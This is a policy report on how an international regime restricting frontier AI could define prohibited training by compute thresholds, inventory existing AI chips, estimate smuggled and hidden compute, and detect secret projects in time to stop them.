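# Detecting and Stopping Secret Frontier AI Development Under an International Monopoly

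## What an exclusive regime must achieve

An exclusive regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international arrangement that restricts the most advanced AI development to one or a few sanctioned projects, or bans it altogether. Proponents fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that whoever built one could do irreparable harm to every country, including their own. The regime would have to bind everyone, because the danger would remain if it bound only cautious developers. It would also have to detect secret violations early enough to stop them.

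No such regime exists in December 2026. AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and political leaders have called for common international principles.

### How developers make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a set of numbers, called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model data (mostly text, along with images, code and worked problems), measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. A later stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

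Running a trained model, called inference, requires only the model's weights and suitable machines, far fewer than training required. Because weights can be copied like any other file, seizing the computers that trained a model achieves little if someone has already moved a copy elsewhere.

Developers combine three inputs: chips, algorithms and data. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. Algorithms and data are information and spread easily, so most proposals for controlling AI start with chips, which are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives five reasons for doing so: frontier AI requires computing power; large installations are hard to conceal; governments can withhold chips, unlike ideas; computing capacity is measurable; and production is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90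 percent of the most advanced AI chips. These reasons reflect how AI is made today, and algorithms that needed far less computation would weaken at least the first two.

Two units measure computation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on real numbers. H100-equivalents measure the capacity of a stock of chips, which is the rate at which it can work. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) converts the processing performance of every AI chip into units of one Nvidia H100, a common data center chip. The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two stocks with the same H100-equivalent total may not be equally good for training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has drafted a treaty against superintelligence, says in its *Summary* (2026) of the treaty that one H100 has three to ten times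 the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training by 2025. At 40 percent utilization, a run of that size would take roughly a month on 10,000 H100s, nine or ten months on 1,000, and fifty years on 16. A limit on the size of a run is therefore little guide to how many chips an evader must hide, because that number also depends on how long the evader is prepared to wait.

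### Three proposals

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the strictest of the detailed plans. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training above a set amount of computation and monitor runs in a range below that limit. All AI chips except those in small clusters would move into facilities open to inspectors. The coalition would also forbid research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help anyone evade the inspectors. People could keep using existing AI. The halt might last decades, and one possible condition for ending it is a globally monitored development project, so an authorized project would come only at the end of the ban, if at all.

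*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning AI development above a ceiling and requiring licences below it. In the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), this ceiling is a thousand times as high as MIRI's. The plan has three phases. The first consists of measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The second, which includes a joint international research project called GUARD, would set up international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry or rogue development. The third would work on powerful AI that humans can control. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaigning organisation ControlAI, was still arguing for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

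In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China move the chips they can find into data centers that each side may audit, then raise a common ceiling on AI capability. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is at about the level of the most gifted humans.

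Plan A forbids everyone from working above the ceiling or outside the audited data centers, though it is not a fully exclusive regime because so many companies take part. A secret project would pose the same problem for it as for the other two.

None of these plans is close to adoption, and their proponents admit it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six who wrote Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is worth recommending a good policy even to an audience that probably will not listen.

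### Detection in time

Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties keep the rules, and enforcement is the response when one of them does not. The two need different tools, since satellite photographs can help locate a data center but cannot shut it down. Enforcement still depends on verification, because a military strike requires a known location. MIRI's draft covers verification and enforcement in separate articles, the first including inspections and intelligence-sharing and the second ranging from trade restrictions to military force. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse verification and technical control in detail but leave open what response would follow detection and whether it would deter anyone.

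According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has called an arms control treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard does not require perfect detection, which Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985) rules out in its opening pages: "Total certainty is unobtainable". It leaves open how large an evasion would have to be to matter.

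Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,500 warheads and one side hides another twenty. The cheater gains very little, because the other side can still retaliate and can build more warheads if the hidden stock grows. Some cheating is tolerable under such a treaty because it has to accumulate before it changes the balance, and because the other side can respond.

An exclusive regime may have neither comfort. Scher and colleagues start from the premise that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. If they are right, one finished project is a significant violation all by itself. Nor could the other parties offset it by building their own, because under a ban they have given up the means, and because a second uncontrolled superintelligence would only add to the danger. The response has to arrive before the project finishes:

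time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to complete

If a secret project needs three years and inspectors find it after two, governments have one year to convince each other and act. MIRI's draft includes measures to shorten this response time, such as giving a state five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach. It does less to lengthen the time a secret project would need. Scher and colleagues thought that dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might leave a violator needing a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to let the chips keep running existing models under inspection, which preserves the benefits of AI but lets a state that breaks the agreement move much faster.

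An exclusive regime can still tolerate some cheating. If a university runs a training job slightly over the limit, it endangers nobody, and it hardly matters if inspectors notice a year late. But the regime must catch any project capable of building dangerous AI. How many breaches are that serious depends on how much computation dangerous AI requires, which nobody knows. MIRI's limits are low because of this uncertainty. They leave room for error but give inspectors many more things to look for.

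Verification under Plan A has to hold only for a limited term. By Alexander's account, the plan's designers expect some chips to stay hidden and calculate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. They want the deal to achieve its purpose before then. They also want to move quickly because agreements between rivals tend to break down, and because cheaper training would eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI on scattered machines that no inspector could find. MIRI's halt has no fixed end, so its inspectors would have to keep succeeding for as long as it lasted.

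### The arithmetic of "every"

Suppose that n groups start secret projects and that the regime stops each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is pⁿ.

| Chance of stopping each project | 1 project | 10 projects | 50 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Solving 95 percent of serious crimes would be an exceptional record for a police force, but a regime that stopped secret AI projects at the same rate would have a 40 percent chance of missing at least one out of ten. Those ten attempts could be spread over the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, at a rate of one every two years.

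The probability p is hard to raise because three steps must all succeed. Inspectors have to find the project in time, governments have to believe them, and the response has to work. If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, p is 0.98³, or about 0.94.

These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the projects' outcomes are independent when they may be correlated. If all ten projects used a concealment method with a 5 percent chance of working everywhere and a 95 percent chance of working nowhere, the regime would stop all ten with probability 0.95 rather than 0.60, but in the remaining cases all ten would succeed. A political collapse of the agreement would similarly free every violator at once.

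Projects also differ in how hard they are to stop, so an average success rate can be misleading. Suppose the regime has a 0.99 probability of stopping each of nine projects, but only a 0.5 probability of stopping a tenth, perhaps inside a powerful state. The chance of stopping all ten is 0.46, and almost all of the risk comes from the tenth.

The number of attempts, n, is not fixed. Visibly punishing the first offender may discourage the next, while a rumour that somebody is getting away with it may encourage others. Falling costs also allow groups to try that could not have done so before.

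The best reply in the regime's defense is that many secret projects would fail even if nobody stopped them, because they would be short of chips and good researchers and unable to hire openly. If a regime stopped 95 percent of secret projects and all the others succeeded, the probability that ten attempts would all fail would be 0.60. If only one in ten projects could succeed when left alone, that probability would rise to 0.95. The case for an exclusive regime therefore rests partly on how difficult frontier AI remains for a small hidden team, which inspectors have little control over.

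### The chain of premises

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into three tasks: ensuring that known data centers follow the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to known data centers, and having inspectors find any capacity that is already hidden. Together, these tasks are meant to keep any capacity large enough for a violation under control. They conclude that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first of the three tasks to become infeasible. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and does not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

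A complete case for an exclusive regime needs more than this. It depends on roughly the following premises:

1. Governments can define the forbidden activity so that an inspector can recognise it and an honest laboratory can keep clear of it.
2. Inspectors can account for nearly all the AI chips that already exist.
3. They can find hidden data centers, and forbidden training runs inside the ones they know about.
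4. They can go on doing so while better chips and algorithms shrink the thing they are looking for.
5. Governments can contain the necessary know-how and notice when researchers return to forbidden work.
6. The states, companies and other groups able to make a serious attempt are few.
7. Inspectors can do better than those who missed secret weapons programs in the past.
8. Accusations are reliable enough for governments to act on the true ones without punishing the innocent.
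9. If a secret project does slip through, the sanctioned project is far enough ahead to make it harmless.
10. Threats and sanctions dissuade most of those who might try.
11. Sabotage or force can stop the rest in time, at a cost that governments will accept.
12. A group of states can manage all this without one dominant power doing the enforcing.

Strength in some of these premises can make up for weakness in others. If a sanctioned project had a large enough lead, the regime could tolerate missing a secret one, but under a total ban there is no sanctioned project to hold that lead. Dissuasion reduces the number of attempts, so a mediocre detection rate might suffice. But dissuasion also depends on detection, because a would-be violator who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment.

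## Which AI development would be prohibited

A ban on superintelligence needs a rule that inspectors can apply before superintelligence exists. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that, so the draft forbids earlier steps in AI development and identifies them mainly by how much computation they use. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

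*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Regulators can measure computation, but they also need the amount of computation to indicate how dangerous a system is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that inspectors could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit addressed the risk.

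### The proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four of them give figures: MIRI's treaty, *A Narrow Path*, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| | MIRI | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
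| Ban on further training of an existing model above | 10²³ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Monitoring or licence above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on clusters above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Registration or licence for clusters above | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

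To place a model in this table, one needs its training FLOP. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, explain the six: it is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to make a prediction and then work backward through the model to correct the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, needs

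6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is six times MIRI's limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow the run, and the other two proposals would not even require a licence for it. MIRI's limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit slightly below the leading models of that summer to allow for better algorithms.

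MIRI's limit on clusters helps enforce its limit on training runs because small clusters take a long time to complete large runs. Sixteen H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The 70-billion-parameter run would take them 31 years. Scher and colleagues estimate one week for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Two years may be "somewhat impractical" for an evader in today's race, as they write, but it is short compared with a halt that could last decades.

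Laws have so far used compute thresholds to regulate developers rather than to ban development. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the 10²⁶ figure over time so that it still affects only a few leading systems. The threshold for a ban, however, has to fall as algorithms improve, because the same capabilities then take less compute.

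In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that can be trained below the threshold must be harmless. Several common techniques put the second condition in doubt.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked problems. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 10¹⁹ FLOP assuming 40 percent utilisation.

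None of the FLOP limits in the table would catch this run. It was a thousandth of the size that MIRI would monitor, and its cluster was the largest that MIRI would leave unregistered. Such small runs are not unusual. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training.

The usual defense is that fine-tuning mostly brings out or redirects abilities a model already has. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found a statistically significant gain, of about 2 percent, only once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent of the original computation. They recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15 percent. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is far tighter, at under 2 percent of the original training computation for the 70-billion-parameter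 model. Still, *s1* shows that averages can hide large gains in a particular skill, which would matter to a regime that feared automated AI research.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month.

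If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. By the formula, training a 70-billion-parameter student on them once would take roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's inspectors would have to approve such a run, but it would use about an eighth of the allowance for further training. The licensing thresholds in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan are hundreds of times higher than this.

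Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model in such ways can cut training computation by up to a factor of ten, and they want regulators to adjust for this. A student model that took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train would then count as 2 × 10²⁴ and exceed MIRI's main limit. Inspectors would first have to establish that distillation had taken place. MIRI's draft gives them access to all the training data for any run above 10²² FLOP, but the open web already contains a lot of AI-written text, so finding some in the data is weak evidence of distillation.

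How much distillation matters depends on the regime. It mainly spreads abilities that the teacher model already has, so under a total halt it would mostly help others approach a fixed frontier. But if a sanctioned project kept advancing and sold access to its models, every answer those models gave customers could help train an unauthorized student model.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used it to turn its V3 model into R1, which reasons at length before answering. The company reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that this stage cost $294,000, for about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

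At 40 percent utilization, that is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, twice MIRI's limit for further training. At 15 percent, it is 0.8 × 10²³, which is legal. Utilization of 15 percent is plausible because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether generating the attempts counts. An inspector and an operator could therefore look at the same records and disagree in good faith about whether R1 was a violation.

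The other proposals' bans would not apply, because V3 and R1 together used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' figures, which is below 10²⁵. However, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however many FLOP they use. That requirement could cover both R1 and *s1* if somebody measured the increase.

Limits on FLOP also depend on inspectors being able to tell where one training run ends and the next begins. Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or disguising work to stay below a threshold, much as money launderers split deposits. The EU's threshold applies to a model's cumulative training computation, while MIRI's draft sets its limits per run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Seferis and Fist think detection is likely feasible because they expect fewer than ten cloud companies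 to be able to host frontier training, and those companies could pool their records. They count a countermeasure as effective if it forces an evader to take three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. Under a halt, the field would not move on, so the delay would be worth much less.

### Inference scaling

Inference scaling means using more computation when a model answers, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. It doesn't change the model's weights, so limits on training don't cover it. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, reported that the company Poetiq had raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent by making it repeatedly check and revise its answers. The cost rose from $0.81 to about $31 a task.

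Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of training thresholds. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much computation at inference is worth about five times as much in pretraining, the long first stage of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, and given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer might then perform like one trained with 10²⁷, the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. OpenAI has already demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

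Ord acknowledges that the equivalence has limits. With many techniques, more computation eventually stops helping, and the gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

That reassurance holds only for some uses. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer that uses 10,000 times as much compute takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Sixteen H100s could do that in about four minutes at 40 percent utilization, which is optimistic for inference, so an unregistered cluster could produce at most about 400 such answers a day. That is plenty for solving one hard problem, but not for replacing a large research staff.

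*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests including inference in any measure of performance. Ord warns that a threshold would then depend on both the model and how someone uses it. He also suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models with extra training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. But that extra training can be tiny, as it was for *s1*, so inspectors could easily miss it. Monitoring how models are used is not yet a solution either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself.

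### Alternatives to counting FLOP

A regime could forbid models that pass tests for certain capabilities, such as automating AI research. This is closer to what people fear, but the test results come too late, because the dangerous model already exists by then. Its owner may be unable to prove to other governments that every copy is gone, since, as Barnett notes, the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Inspectors could therefore test models during training. MIRI's draft allows them to demand intermediate versions of a model and to pause the run if those versions look worrying. Tests on small, legal models would also show when the FLOP limits had become too generous. These measures don't help with a training run that inspectors don't know about.

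MIRI's draft also includes a list of approved training methods. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must be present and approve the run in writing. The list will be slow to adapt, so a hospital with a better way of training a diagnostic model might have to wait for two rival governments, either of which could refuse. But a halt is meant to cause some delay, and the draft allows exemptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. The list also gives inspectors something definite to check, since finding a method that is not on it is evidence of forbidden research.

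Limits on chips are the easiest rule for an inspector to apply, because they require counting equipment rather than interpreting a program, but they cover many harmless owners. Under MIRI's definition, a cluster must be registered if its chips exceed 16 H100s in computing power or total memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between machines or work together on a task. Read literally, this would cover two unrelated firms with ten H100s each in the same building. It could also cover military computers that have nothing to do with AI, because the draft does not clearly distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues reply that very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that registered owners could keep using their chips for permitted work.

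Licensing by purpose would, for example, permit a large model for weather forecasting but forbid one of the same size for general reasoning. The objection is that purpose is subjective, since a developer can describe a general model as a medical assistant, and it may really be one. Inspectors can look for objective signs, such as its training data, because a model trained only on driving video is unlikely to become a general scientist. MIRI's draft removes part of the problem with a legal presumption that any unauthorized development that breaks its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. This makes prosecution easier but makes an honest mistake more dangerous, because the draft also permits military action against such attempts as a last resort.

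### Loopholes and disputed accusations

An unclear rule leaves some activities open to being read as either legal or illegal. A government that wants to cheat can carry out those activities and cite the lenient reading, while a rival with the same facts cites the strict one. Inspectors create a loophole if they allow all of these activities, but if they treat them all as violations, they will accuse honest laboratories, and a real violator can then dismiss the charge against it as another technicality.

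Broad definitions do not remove the difficulty. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude software such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods. The technical body they propose could also change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. This would help close new loopholes, but it could also make a training run illegal after a laboratory had planned it.

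Scher and colleagues favor numerical limits to prevent disputes over interpretation, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, based on yields estimated from seismic waves. Many seismologists disagreed, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada and made Soviet explosions look larger. The limit was clear, but the two governments did not agree on detailed rules for measuring yields until 1990.

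The method of measurement hardly matters for a large pretraining run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times MIRI's limit on any reasonable count, so inspectors with access to the records could easily recognise it. The method matters much more near the limit, as the case of R1 shows. One remedy would be to count every hour of chip time at the chip's full rated speed, whatever the chip was doing. R1 would then come to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, clearly over the limit, and both sides could check the figure from the chip logs. However, this rule would disadvantage honest laboratories. A laboratory that ran its chips at 40 percent utilization would reach the limit after only 40 percent of the computation that the treaty nominally allowed.

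## Counting the AI chips that already exist

Inspectors can easily check a limit on AI chips by counting them, but they first have to know where the chips are. No government has kept a worldwide register of AI chips, and owners have been buying them for years, often through resellers in other countries.

### How an inventory works

The natural starting point is production. TSMC and the other factories know how many processors they have made. Chip designers such as Nvidia, and the companies that build chips into servers, know who first bought them. Owners then declare what they hold and where they keep it, and inspectors visit to count the machines and check serial numbers. After that comes a subtraction:

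missing chips = chips produced − chips counted − chips shown to be destroyed

The steps can be used to check one another. Comparing an owner's declaration with sales records can reveal that the owner left out a building. Sales records go out of date when buyers resell chips, but a physical count can catch this.

Something like this happened on a small scale at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on smuggling from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own catalogue of equipment at the company's sites listed about 86,000. Comparing the two figures shows that about 50,000 are missing, but not where they are. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

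Gaps also have innocent causes. Some chips are still in crates because their data center isn't ready, others broke and were scrapped, and clerks make mistakes. Inspectors will therefore always find some gap, and they need to know how large it has to be before it suggests that someone is hiding chips.

### The public count so far

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's 2025 data, put the world total at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and identified the facilities that house about 3 million, or 15 percent of the total.

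These chip counts are in H100-equivalents. Anyone counting actual devices would have to convert them, because Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and its older A100 as about a third of one. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt at a national inventory by the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents. The smuggling report implies a similar total of about 22 million, since it equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

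The total is also out of date. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the stock would have to slightly more than double every year. At that rate it would pass 40 million by the end of 2026, and each percentage point of error in the inventory would hide twice as many chips as a year earlier.

The 15 percent figure overstates the problem. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities and used public sources, whereas inspectors would have the owners' books, and most big companies would presumably declare their data centers. The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents would be harder to count. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

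Even well-documented chips are hard to count to within a few percent. ChinaTalk is most confident about China's legal imports, since the sellers are public companies that report their sales. It estimates these imports at 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 395,000 to 570,000. It estimates all the computing available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes about a million that Chinese customers rent abroad.

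A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their work and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement makes the rough size of the Chinese stock more credible, but it helps little in finding a secret project. Nobody outside the project sees its workload, so an estimate based on demand leaves it out.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls provide the best evidence of how well tracing works against people who want to avoid it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have continued to ship them there. Using two methods, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

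One way to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China is to start with known allegations. The researchers collected allegations from indictments and news investigations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from a single case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The researchers reduced the total because some allegations are unproven and some shipments may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists notice about a quarter of smuggling. Their range for that share is 10 to 80 percent in the report's text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote, so the result depends heavily on judgment. Their median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

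The other method is based on the market inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal and dealers advertise. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, roughly 200 to 12,000. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The combined estimate averages random draws from each route, giving more weight to the trade route. Its interval is narrower than either original because the averaging treats the two routes' errors as independent. The routes share some journalism and probably some chips, so the true uncertainty is likely wider.

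ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips is lower, at 452,000, but well inside Epoch AI's interval. Its median for 2025 alone rose by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, after a single indictment made the Supermicro case public. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips that were still reaching China, including through purchases by universities.

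If China joined the international monopoly, it could use powers that American customs officers lack. Its police could shut down dealers in smuggled chips, and an amnesty might persuade ordinary companies to declare the chips they had bought. But a government that wanted to keep some chips undeclared would have good reason to choose smuggled ones, because foreign sales records list someone else as the buyer.

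### How many chips would stay hidden

One of the researchers behind MIRI's treaty guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but admits that nobody knows. The guess includes chips that owners hide before the agreement and other hardware they might pool.

*Covert AI Projects*, the AI Futures Project's supplement to Plan A, assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal, and that China carries out the diversion and the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It forecasts with 80 percent confidence that China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing when the deal starts without having given the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Scott Alexander's figure in *Introducing Plan A*, 98.5 percent of chips found and 1.5 percent hidden, is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that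 range.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of a stock of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher: chips that escape monitoring | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.5% |
| AI Futures Project: chips China could divert in the year before a deal | 20,000–280,000 | 0.1–1.4% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten: chips left after tracing owners | about 1,000,000 | about 5% |
| Epoch AI: chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000–1,600,000 | 1.5–8% |

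The bottom two rows are larger partly because they measure an easier kind of concealment. Smuggled chips are missing from export records, but many of them are probably running in commercial data centers that Chinese officials could find in a week. For Plan A, it matters whether those officials would want to find them. Its forecast also assumes a year's head start, but negotiating such a treaty could easily take longer, and every government would know what was coming. If the world's stock reaches 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, the same percentages would amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million.

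Small percentages of such a large stock are a lot of computing. One percent of 20 million is 200,000 H100-equivalents. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) they perform

200,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 700 times MIRI's limit on a training run and two-thirds of the way to the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*. The calculation favors the evader, who would have to gather and connect the chips and could not ask Nvidia for repairs. But an evader could be very inefficient and still exceed MIRI's limit. Even 10,000 H100s, the bottom of the MIRI researcher's range, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

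To keep hidden chips from performing more than 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to leave no more than about 80 H100s unaccounted for, or 0.0004 percent of the total. No inventory will be that accurate, but one can give a rough upper limit on the size of a secret project. A defender of MIRI's treaty then has to argue that a project of that size would fail or be detected in another way, for example through the building and electricity it needs.

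### New chips and China's factories

Chips that have not been made yet would be much easier for inspectors to count. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in their production. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce that high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count processors, memory stacks and finished packages separately and check whether the numbers match. They would also need to watch the destruction of defective parts, because a factory could otherwise report good chips as defective. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

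Old chips have already passed through these bottlenecks and scattered. But if inspectors can control new chips, they need to complete only one search for the old ones.

An inventory that covered only finished AI chips would miss stockpiled components, which their owner could assemble later. *The H20 Problem*, a briefing by the American think tank IFP, reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced processor dies (bare pieces of silicon, before packaging) for Chinese firms' AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules. Huawei also stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect.

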